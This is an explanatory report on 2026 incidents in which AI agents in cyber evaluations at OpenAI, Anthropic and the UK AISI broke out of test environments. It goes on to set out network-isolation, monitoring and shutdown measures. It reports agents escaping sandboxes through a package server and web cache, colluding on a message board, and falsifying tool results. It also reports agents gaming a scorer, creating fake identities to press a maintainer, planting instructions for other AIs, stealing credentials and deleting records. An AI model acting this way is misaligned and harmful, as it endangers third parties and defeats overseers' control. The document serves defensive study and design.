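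The rebuild addressed the flaws OpenAI knew about, but the server still had its internet connection and other, undiscovered flaws. On 9 July, an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its container tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but they did not cover the indirect path through Artifactory, a server the agent was allowed to use, and the agent then got out that way.

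Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but their safeguards had been reduced.

OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board on the package server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

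METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and had already worked out the flag by cheating. They expected that the scorer might also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores, as OpenAI acknowledges.

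### The effects on Hugging Face and OpenAI

On 10 July an agent found working access tokens for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The agents used these tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands there, starting on 11 July. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one worker, a program that processes datasets, to having administrative access across several groups of machines.

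By 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents had run code on 41 production workers and taken full control of at least one production machine. They had downloaded four private code repositories and copied credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. They also altered a private repository and drafted a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never went into production.

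Some of the stolen data belonged to Hugging Face's users. One agent downloaded a private 731 MB file from a user's account, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before either company had connected the attack to OpenAI. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attacker's activity log. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it checked that the software it publishes was clean. It was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. The company revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the attack to law enforcement.

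The agents took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and ran parts of the attack from it. They did not breach Modal's own platform. They also used someone's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name, to store tools and stolen credentials.

Agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. Starting on 9 July, they replaced a trusted software image in the package server's storage with one they controlled. Their code would have run in any other test that loaded the image, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring software. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and got back into the package server using material that earlier agents had left in its storage.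 They also created public connections that could have exposed part of the research environment to the internet.

OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or how its products ran. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster. On 25 July, they stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI has since redesigned the network around such tests.

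Outside investigators examined only part of these events. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR lists the formal start date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. The outside review did not cover the training runs in May or the takeover of OpenAI's cluster on 19 July, so the public account of those events comes from OpenAI.

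The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 very long transcripts. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents under test had falsified. METR noticed only small trials of this technique but could not rule out having missed larger ones. Its exact counts are estimates, but its overall picture of a large, coordinated attack is well supported because it also had the messages themselves.

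An OpenAI research model wrote its own network code after its proxy failed. It also probed Amazon's cloud services for a way to reach the internet, Kovacs reported in November.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations.

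Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of its test environments. The evaluation company Irregular had built them, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left them connected. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. The prompts did not specify which systems were part of the exercise or limit where Claude could look for the flag.

The most serious damage came from four runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The test's fictional target company happened to share its name with a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company, obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run it eventually recognised that the systems were real but carried on. Anthropic's later *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)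 adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent that company's credentials back to Claude, which used them to get into one of the company's databases.

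In the last of the three incidents, an internal research model could not reach its intended target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the application as real and unrelated to the test.

The count of three affected organisations covers only those whose systems Claude entered, not any others that ran the PyPI package. When Anthropic published its report, it had managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

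By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and then broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts that included this run. This brought the total to seven runs, all in environments from the same partner and with the same false statement about internet access. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others, but does not consider it more severe.

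In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September, it concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it acknowledges that checking for internet access before the tests would have helped reveal the mistake.

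METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* found that no agent had tried to escape the virtual machines.

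The weakness was that the agents could contact almost anyone. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that models with safety training didn't need such instructions. It later acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of open access as models improved.

The test compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. All the activity took place between 25 and 28 July.

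In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files, some with harmful contents, directly to real people, and planted instructions where it expected other people's AI tools to pick them up.

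AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it mentions limited effects in contained circumstances. In one case, a member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI (2026) repeated in October that the incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) nevertheless says the agents' actions affected real people and organisations. The two statements are compatible because the attempted attacks failed, but the agents still deceived people and took up their time, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its rules.

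A list of permitted domains might not have prevented this, because it would probably have included GitHub, which hosts many security tools. AISI is now adding more detailed network controls to its tests.

### Why the 19 actions are not 19 incidents

Most of the 19 actions AISI counted came from one agent pursuing one plan. To get its code accepted, it needed false identities and a way to influence the maintainer, so each action made the next more likely. Counting the steps separately helps show what happened, but it doesn't mean that agents made 19 separate decisions to target outsiders.

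Even the 10 runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so they could begin with resources they might never have created themselves.

The same problem is much larger in OpenAI's case because the agents recruited one another. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% of them joined in. The roughly 700 attackers are better treated as part of one incident than as 700 separate failures.

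### What the rates can and can't say

Dividing the number of affected runs by the number reviewed gives these rates:

| Test | Runs | Affected runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents that attacked Hugging Face | Tens of thousands | About 700 | Roughly 0.7–3.5% |
| Anthropic, July review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,501 |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
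| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

METR does not give the exact number of agents that OpenAI launched, so the range in the first row assumes between 20,000 and 100,000.

AISI counted attempts to act against outsiders, including those that failed, while Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude gained access to a real organisation's systems. AISI's reported rate was about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but it might be zero under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's rate would probably be higher if it included failed attempts, because some of its runs may have included attacks that didn't work.

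The settings also differed. All of AISI's agents had an open internet connection. Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 of Anthropic's runs, but it may not have been online in all of them. If it was online in only a small fraction, the rate among those runs would be much higher. AISI also repeated one difficult challenge, with faulty instructions in some runs, while Anthropic reviewed a much larger collection of tests. The runs in which Claude broke into real systems each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a shorter task gives an agent fewer opportunities to go wrong.

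The tests also differed in which safeguards they removed. OpenAI's agents lacked several layers of protection, and a model that customers have never used carried out most of the attack. After the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The rates in the table therefore don't estimate how often a released product would do this in ordinary use.

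The counts also depended on how thorough the reviews were. AISI had only 122 runs to examine and combined automated scans with expert analysis. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search its much larger collection, and that search missed the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

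The fourth incident can't simply be added to Anthropic's rate, because the 141,006 runs don't include the set in which it occurred. The 481 million transcripts include training logs and tests unrelated to hacking, so dividing seven runs by that total gives about one in 69 million, which is far more reassuring than the evidence justifies.

Other searches are less complete. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. By then, AISI had scanned about 40,000 of its past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

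The fairest comparison is between the models in AISI's test, because the same team ran and reviewed all of them under similar conditions. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, which suggests that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later recreated the test in simulation and also found the problems particularly prominent in Mythos 5, though other companies' models behaved similarly. The size of the gap is less certain, because one agent left accounts behind for others, which may have raised the number of affected runs.

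## Why put code-executing runtimes in a separate network project?

OpenAI's agents could move from a test container to a package server, and later to a research cluster, because the systems were connected and some held credentials for others. A company can limit how far an agent could move this way by running the agent's code in a separate cloud project with few connections to other systems.

### What a project separates

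A Google Cloud project is the equivalent of an AWS account. An identity created in one project has no rights in another until someone grants them. AWS enforces quotas separately for each account. If an agent starts thousands of machines by mistake, it uses up its own account's quota, and the company's website, in another account, can still add servers. Each project also has its own activity logs, so it's easier to see what the agent did.

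AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* rates the risk of not separating workloads this way as high. One common mistake it lists is putting unrelated workloads in the same account when their data differs in sensitivity. Running an agent that executes strangers' code in the same account as a customer database would be an extreme case.

Separate projects in the same organisation can still share administrators. Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* explains that every project inherits the roles granted at organisation level, and gives the example of a networking team that manages all the company's networks through one such role. An attacker who takes over a team member's account could open up both the agent's network and the production network. By default, the company's top Google Workspace administrator can also assign cloud roles, so an attacker who steals that administrator's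 login may be able to do the same.

Administrators sometimes reconnect networks they had separated. Peering joins two networks privately, while Google's Shared VPC lets several projects put their machines on one network owned by a "host" project. According to Google Cloud's *Hierarchical firewall policies*, those machines follow the organisation-level firewall rules of the host project. Moving the agent's project into a tightly restricted folder could therefore leave its machines under the looser rules of the host project's folder.

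A shared software registry also links the agent's project to production. If the agent's project can write to the registry from which production servers fetch their programs, the agent can change what those servers run.

### A three-project design

Suppose the developer's employer runs its agents on Google Cloud and divides the work among three projects:

- **Control** runs the controller (the harness), which calls the model, passes on its commands and holds the credentials.
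- **Execution** runs the code that the agent writes. Its machines have no service account, which is the identity a program uses to ask the cloud for access.
- **Data** stores the company's repositories, customer files and finished results.

The table lists every permitted connection. The system in the first column opens the connection.

| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's laptop | Control | Submit a task and read the result |
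| Controller | Model provider's API | Send prompts, using the company's key |
| Controller | Execution | Copy in files, run commands and collect output |
| Controller | Data | Read the task's files and save its results |
| Download job in Control | Package registry | Fetch approved packages |
| Download job in Control | Execution | Supply a read-only disk of packages |
| Each machine | Its own metadata server | Get a network address, the time and answers to name lookups |

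Neither Execution nor Data opens a connection to another project or the internet. Control connects to Execution through a private link, which exposes a single service to another network. Peering would instead connect the two networks in full, and the firewall would then have to separate them.

Packages arrive on a disk because a live package server would give the agent's code something to attack. After the July incident, Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI similarly told the technology news site The Stack that the agent should ask people or other agents outside the sandbox for packages, and that they should put the files in a read-only location. Using a disk is slower, since an installation may fail several times before the disk holds everything it needs. The download job handles strangers' files, so it should run on its own machine, without access to the controller's keys.

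According to Hammadi's *OpenAI Agents SDK*, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents also keeps the controller separate from the sandbox. It lets developers mount cloud storage inside the sandbox, but the employer should leave that option off here because a mount would connect Execution directly to Data.

### If an attacker takes over the execution project

If hostile code escapes its sandbox and takes control of every machine in Execution, it can read the files of every task running there. If several customers share one execution project, the escape exposes all of their current tasks, which is a good reason to give each customer with sensitive data a separate project.

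The code can also contact each machine's metadata server, because Google Cloud always allows this traffic, whatever the firewall rules are. According to AWS, its security groups, the usual firewall for a machine, don't filter traffic to the metadata service, the equivalent service for containers or Amazon's DNS either. An attacker would normally look for temporary keys on the metadata server. According to OpenAI, its agents obtained such keys in July from the metadata service on Hugging Face's machines. The machines in this design have no service account, so their metadata servers hold no such keys.

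DNS lookups are harder to control because they can carry data out and Google's metadata server answers them too. A firewall rule that blocks all outbound traffic does not stop these lookups, so the operator has to restrict the resolver separately. AWS's *Security group rules* points customers to Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall for the same purpose.

The most valuable target left is the controller. The attacker can't open a connection to it but can reply when the controller connects, because Google's firewall automatically allows replies and has no setting to block them. These replies are untrusted, like the output any harness receives, and might mislead the model into requesting another customer's files. The controller should limit the size of replies and lock the list of files when the task starts, so that a misled model can't add to it.

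The attacker still has no route to stored customer data or production systems, and doesn't have the company's model key. If everything had run in one project with a shared identity, the attacker might have reached all of these. But the controller connects to everything, so an attacker who took it over would gain most of what the design protects. It should be a small program that does little besides pass messages.

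### How to find transitive paths

An administrator can look for transitive paths by listing every service that Execution can contact, including those the firewall doesn't control. For each service, she adds anything that a request from Execution could make it contact, then does the same for each addition. If the internet or the data project ends up on the list, she has found a path.

The list is short in the design above, but most companies have more shared services, and OpenAI's experience shows how easily people overlook them. The Stack reports that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a talk on the company's sandboxes on 1 July and argued for microVMs as the strongest practical barrier. Days later, agents got out through the package server. The Stack concluded that the sandboxes themselves were not the problem, but OpenAI later reported that two agents had also taken control of the virtual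 machines around their containers. OpenAI responded by requiring microVMs for every workload in that environment. Even a perfect microVM, however, would have left the package server reachable.

A web cache can also give agents a path to the internet. OpenAI gave some training runs access to one to retrieve web pages, but on 26 May agents also used it to send requests that created things online. Using access tokens that other people had left exposed online, they set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. Five minutes after deploying it, they were using it to run a Google search. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode contributed to the July attack. A cache that serves only stored copies would not have passed the requests on.

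Private links deserve the same suspicion because, although they keep traffic off the public internet, the service at the other end may have its own internet connection. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, written before the incident, describes a default-deny policy for outbound traffic and extensive use of private links to keep the allowlist short. On 20 July OpenAI deleted the private links between its research containers and the web cache.

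Two systems that never contact each other directly can communicate through shared storage. After breaking into Hugging Face's machines, the agents controlled them through a public dataset. A program on each machine checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the results to it. A bucket (a cloud storage folder) that both Execution and an outsider can write to would work the same way. As with GitHub, one domain on an allowlist may cover both the company's bucket and the attacker's.

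Build systems run code automatically when someone proposes a change, often with powerful credentials. The agents drafted a change to Hugging Face's code. Nobody merged it, but the build system ran it, and it made a network connection. At OpenAI, agents stole build-system tokens from the disk of a compromised machine on the same day that they read the stored secrets. A build system that receives an agent's results should treat them as untrusted code until someone has reviewed them.

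The map may be wrong, so it needs testing. Google Cloud can display the rules that apply to a machine after inheritance, which would reveal the Shared VPC mistake. Anthropic recommends that evaluators first analyse the sandbox's configuration and then ask the model to try to escape. People should supervise the test closely and run it without internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. The evaluators should also tell the model to stop and report if it gets out.

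### Service perimeters

Google's VPC Service Controls close some of the paths through storage. An administrator draws a perimeter around one or more projects, and Google Cloud blocks requests that cross the perimeter to or from protected managed services, such as Cloud Storage, unless a rule allows them. Without such a rule, copying a file between two buckets works only if both are inside the perimeter.

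The perimeter check is separate from the permission system. If someone steals the controller's credentials and uses them from another network, Google can refuse the request even though the credentials are valid. If someone accidentally makes a bucket public, the perimeter still keeps outsiders from reading it. The employer could put Control and Data inside one perimeter and Execution inside another. Code in Execution then couldn't write to an attacker's bucket, even with the attacker's own key.

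A perimeter doesn't block other companies' services on the internet, so it can't replace the firewall. It also doesn't cover every Google service, but Google offers an address range that gives access only to the ones it does cover. Details such as bucket names can sometimes cross the perimeter unchecked, and Google advises customers to control those through permissions.

A "bridge" between two perimeters works in both directions, so one that lets Data send files to Execution also lets Execution read from Data. The cloud-security company Native points out that an ingress or egress rule can grant a single named exception instead. It also notes that the machines Google uses to build software run outside the perimeter by default, so code inside the perimeter that can start a build may also be able to run outside it.

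Turning on a perimeter often breaks something. In dry-run mode, Google logs the requests it would have refused but lets them through. An administrator can use these logs to find forgotten dependencies before enforcement begins. Each dependency may also belong on the list of transitive paths.

### Why a workload must not control its own boundary

If code in the Execution project can edit the firewall, the firewall gives no protection against an attacker who has taken over the project. OpenAI's agents changed a network boundary in this way on 19 July, when they used stolen cloud credentials to create internet-facing load balancers, which receive outside traffic and distribute it among machines. OpenAI now prevents anyone from creating these in its research environment.

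On Google Cloud, an administrator can put the important rules above the project, on the organisation or on a folder of projects. A project's own rules can't override them. For the folder that holds Execution, three rules would do:

| Priority | Direction | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Inbound | Allow the link from Control to reach the sandbox service |
| 900 | Inbound | Deny everything else |
| 900 | Outbound | Deny everything |

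Google applies the rule with the lowest number first. The two "deny" rules are essential because Google passes any connection that matches no explicit rule to the project's own firewall, which an attacker might control. None of the rules take effect until someone attaches the policy to the folder.

Changing such a policy and attaching it require separate organisation-level roles, and no identity that the agents' systems use should have either. Deployment pipelines are easy to forget. If a pipeline updates both the firewall and the agent's software, anyone who takes over the pipeline can open the firewall.

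These policies have gaps too. For most of Google's proxy-type load balancers, they control only the traffic from the load balancer to the machines behind it, not what it accepts from the internet. They also don't work on networks that use remote direct memory access (RDMA), a fast connection common in AI training clusters. A new firewall rule that denies traffic applies only to new connections, so a team responding to an attack also has to stop the machines.

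### Controls that fail independently

Both the sandbox and the network around it can block outbound traffic. Two blocks are much better than one only if the same event is unlikely to defeat both. Suppose an attacker could get past each block in 1 of 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, she gets past both in 1 of 10,000. But if both blocks allow traffic to the same package server, and she can break into that server in 1 of 100 attempts, her chance of getting out is again about 1 in 100, however good the blocks are. A package server made OpenAI's other network controls ineffective in this way.

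Two blocks can fail together if they share exceptions or administration. If one configuration file sets both, a typing error can open both. If the sandbox's machine stores a key that can edit the cloud firewall, an attacker who breaks out of the sandbox can open the firewall too. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* suggests a local rule against contacting the metadata service. This rule is useful against ordinary programs, but an attacker who controls the machine can remove it.

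The host should therefore enforce the sandbox's limits, and the cloud provider's network should enforce the project's limits, with different people or credentials controlling each. This is somewhat less convenient, because allowing a new destination then takes two changes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI published its changes in three documents in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared on 18 August, and the technical report and a shorter summary followed on 26 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared on 31 August.

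| Company | Reported as done | Still under way at the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed the package server from its research containers; required microVMs there; blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers; barred high-risk workloads from direct or indirect internet access | Narrowing outbound access across all research clusters; isolating or replacing the remaining shared services; moving paused workloads to the new environment; automating attacks on its own boundaries |
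| Anthropic | Blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default; retired shared internal services; reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data; moved high-risk cyber-test sandboxes to stronger isolation | Fixing sandbox misconfigurations; testing whether models can escape its virtual machines; preventing staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections |

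It is not always clear which column a change belongs in. OpenAI's technical report puts its network redesign under the heading "Changes made", but describes outbound access as "being restricted". On 18 August the company wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" the new requirements. High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service for certain tasks, so their isolation depends on how well OpenAI controls that cache.

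OpenAI designed the new network so that one compromised workload or service can't open a path to the internet by itself. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each impose separate network limits on high-risk workloads. The strictest requirements apply to cyber-related work and to Astra, a model then in development. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused Astra activities that did not meet them. The company acknowledged great cost and delays to its research.

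Much of Anthropic's work predates the incidents. Its security team began a company-wide effort in April, and about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where it had relied largely on the test environment being configured correctly. When it later reviewed recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used several misconfigurations in its sandboxes, though none had led to a breach outside.

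Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow stricter rules. By default, the environment for a cyber evaluation has no internet access and can reach only the model's API. The evaluator keeps the API keys outside the environment and checks the whole configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

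The three-project design is slightly stricter than this rule, because the controller calls the model and so the execution project doesn't even need access to the API. If an evaluator's harness runs inside the test environment, that environment must be able to reach the API.

### Subnet, project or disconnected network?

The cheapest way to separate the agent's machines is to put them in their own subnet, which is a range of addresses within one network. The most expensive is an air gap, which means physically disconnecting the network.

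| | Separate subnet | Separate project | Disconnected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Firewall rules between groups of machines; identities, administrators and quotas stay shared | Separate identities, permissions and quotas as well; top-level administrators stay shared | No network route to the outside |
| Cost | A few firewall rules | More set-up and upkeep | Dedicated hardware, and staff to move files in and out |
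| Lost function | Very little | Direct access to company services and live packages | Hosted models, live packages, remote administration and quick updates |

A subnet's protection depends on someone writing firewall rules. Google's default network allows connections between all its machines, so a new subnet there is open to its neighbours until an administrator changes that. On AWS, a security group's default outbound rule allows all traffic. A separate project needs firewall rules too, but it also limits what a stolen identity can do. The project itself costs little. For example, AWS's basic tool for managing many accounts is free, although some additions cost extra.

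Some security specialists think powerful models need stronger isolation. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture, who considers air gaps no longer optional for tests of such models. Keirstead told The Stack that high-security tests normally use a data diode, a device that physically limits data to one direction. Sidhu and Keirstead both work for companies that sell security services or products, and neither gives a cost. Their argument is still sound for the attack on Hugging Face, which agents couldn't have carried out without a route to the internet.

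An air gap wouldn't have prevented everything that happened in July, because agents could still have taken over the package server and the research cluster if those had been on the same disconnected network. The model also has to run on that network, which means putting expensive processors and the model's weights there. A company that rents its model over the internet can't do this. Updates arrive late, so known flaws stay unpatched for longer, and someone still has to carry the results out and check them.

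For a company whose agents write and test ordinary software, a separate project with outbound traffic blocked at a level above the project gives most of the benefit and is still manageable. A subnet may be enough for an agent that handles only public code and has no credentials. The case for an air gap is strongest at a laboratory that removes a model's safeguards and asks it to break into computers, because the test exercises the same skill the model would need to exploit a flaw in the boundary.

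## How would an organisation notice that a control had failed?

When a filter stops working, the agent usually carries on with its task, so nobody complains. An organisation has to look for the failure in its records. Anthropic learned of its models' intrusions only by searching old test records. Each kind of record covers only some of the ways data can get out.

### Which record reveals which failure

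| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Extension inventory | An extension nobody approved, or an unexpected new version | New instructions from the maker's server; browsers the company doesn't manage |
| New OAuth grants | An employee connecting an unassessed tool | Theft of a token from an older grant |
| Token use | An app reading far more than usual, or from an unfamiliar network | Slow theft that resembles normal work |
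| Endpoint alerts | Malware, network scanning, unusual access to key files | Harmful actions by an approved agent with valid credentials |
| Refused connections | A hijacked agent, or a rule that is too strict | Anything sent through a permitted destination |
| Name lookups | Contact with a new domain, or data hidden in lookups | Direct connections to an address; lookups by a shared server |
| Traffic volume | Bulk copying | A stolen key, which may be only a few dozen characters long |

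The first two records list permissions, so they change when someone adds a tool but may stay the same when an approved tool becomes harmful. A log of new grants would not have revealed the Drift thefts, because the customers had already connected Drift. Logs of token use could have shown the large exports from Salesforce.

Refused connections can give an early warning. OpenAI brought its rebuilt package server online early on 6 July, and within twelve hours the server had refused three requests for outside addresses. Less than two days after the rebuild, agents were using the server to reach the internet. Investigating the refusals might have revealed that the server was still under attack.

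Operators should also log what every shared service contacts, not just the sandbox's direct connections. A log of those direct connections would have shown agents contacting the package server, as they were supposed to. The server's own outbound log would have shown it contacting a public bug tracker on 8 July, which a package server has little reason to do.

OpenAI is also adding tripwires. One common kind is a fake access key left where no legitimate task would use it, so any attempt to use it is suspicious.

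A single record may look harmless until someone compares it with others. Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts and discovered the July intrusion by correlating several signals.

The workload must not be able to alter these records. METR found falsified tool results in some of the agents' transcripts, although OpenAI says the logs its monitors read were unaffected. Records also have to be kept long enough to find incidents months later. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and could not have done so if it had deleted the transcripts after 90 days.

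### Checks before an agent starts

The operator can test the boundary by starting a sandbox exactly as the agent's sandbox will start, with the same image, account and network rules. From inside, a short script should try to reach:

- a public website, both by name and by numerical address
- a test domain the company owns, whose name server will show whether a lookup got out
- the cloud metadata service
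- a production database and a neighbouring sandbox
- an unlisted website, through each shared service that fetches files.

The script should also try to contact one permitted destination. If that fails too, the network may be down, and the other failures don't show that the control works. The operator then checks that the refused attempts appeared in the log and that the alert reached the person on call.

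The script should run again after every change to the firewall, proxy, sandbox image or shared services. Ideally it should also run before every launch, because an environment can become unsafe even when nobody has changed it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally checks whether the fictional names in its tests belong to real organisations, but missed one little-known domain. Irregular now wants to repeat these checks before each run because people keep registering new domains.

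A script covers only the routes its author thought of. Testers can look for other routes, with written permission that defines what they may attack and names someone who can halt the test. They should pay particular attention to shared services like OpenAI's package server.

Anthropic requires outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network configuration and supervise an escape attempt. Evaluators should also confirm before a run that the task is solvable, because agents with an impossible task often look for a way around it. OpenAI's experience supports this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

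Every prompt should also state which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Anthropic wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the first is still a valid instruction, but the second becomes false and may lead the model to think that real systems are simulated.

During the run, a monitor that has been given the scope should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

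### Detection times in 2026

| Case | Activity began | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, administrator rights on the package server | 26 June | Port-sweep alert on 27 June; compromise confirmed on 5 July | 1 day to the alert, 9 to confirmation |
| OpenAI, renewed internet access | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Hugging Face, commands run on its servers | 11 July | By 16 July | At most 5 days |
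| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days |
| Anthropic, incidents disclosed in July | April (the earliest) | 23–24 July | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

A port sweep, which searches for services that accept connections, often precedes an attack. OpenAI's responders traced the 27 June sweep to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems. Another team had already seen both message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Yet OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July compromise did not know about the message board.

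AISI's alert came from data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. An agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The alert itself came late, however. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and an agent that avoided Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

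Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular says such reviews are difficult because the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It adds that most monitoring tools also flag the attacks the model is supposed to carry out, so real incidents are hard to find among the many false alarms.

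Anthropic later tested whether newer monitors would have caught its three main incidents. It reports that monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught them. Monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards missed the malicious PyPI package because they relied on Mythos 5's argument that its environment was simulated. A network log would help here because it records connections regardless of the model's reasoning.

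### Who can stop a run?

After the 27 June alert, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI does not say that they lacked the authority to stop it, or who made the final decision. A port sweep may have seemed normal in a hacking test, but the staff also knew that the agents were misusing the package server. No clear rule required them to stop the evaluation at that point, and the agents continued until the server failed a week later.

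The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read the 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

Under OpenAI's new rules, its monitoring system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under these rules, responders would have paused the 19 July runs by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

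OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is building tools to halt every run of a particular test or agent at once, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the alert. In the long term, it wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Anthropic's classifier for internal cyber tests already blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

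OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. It also says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

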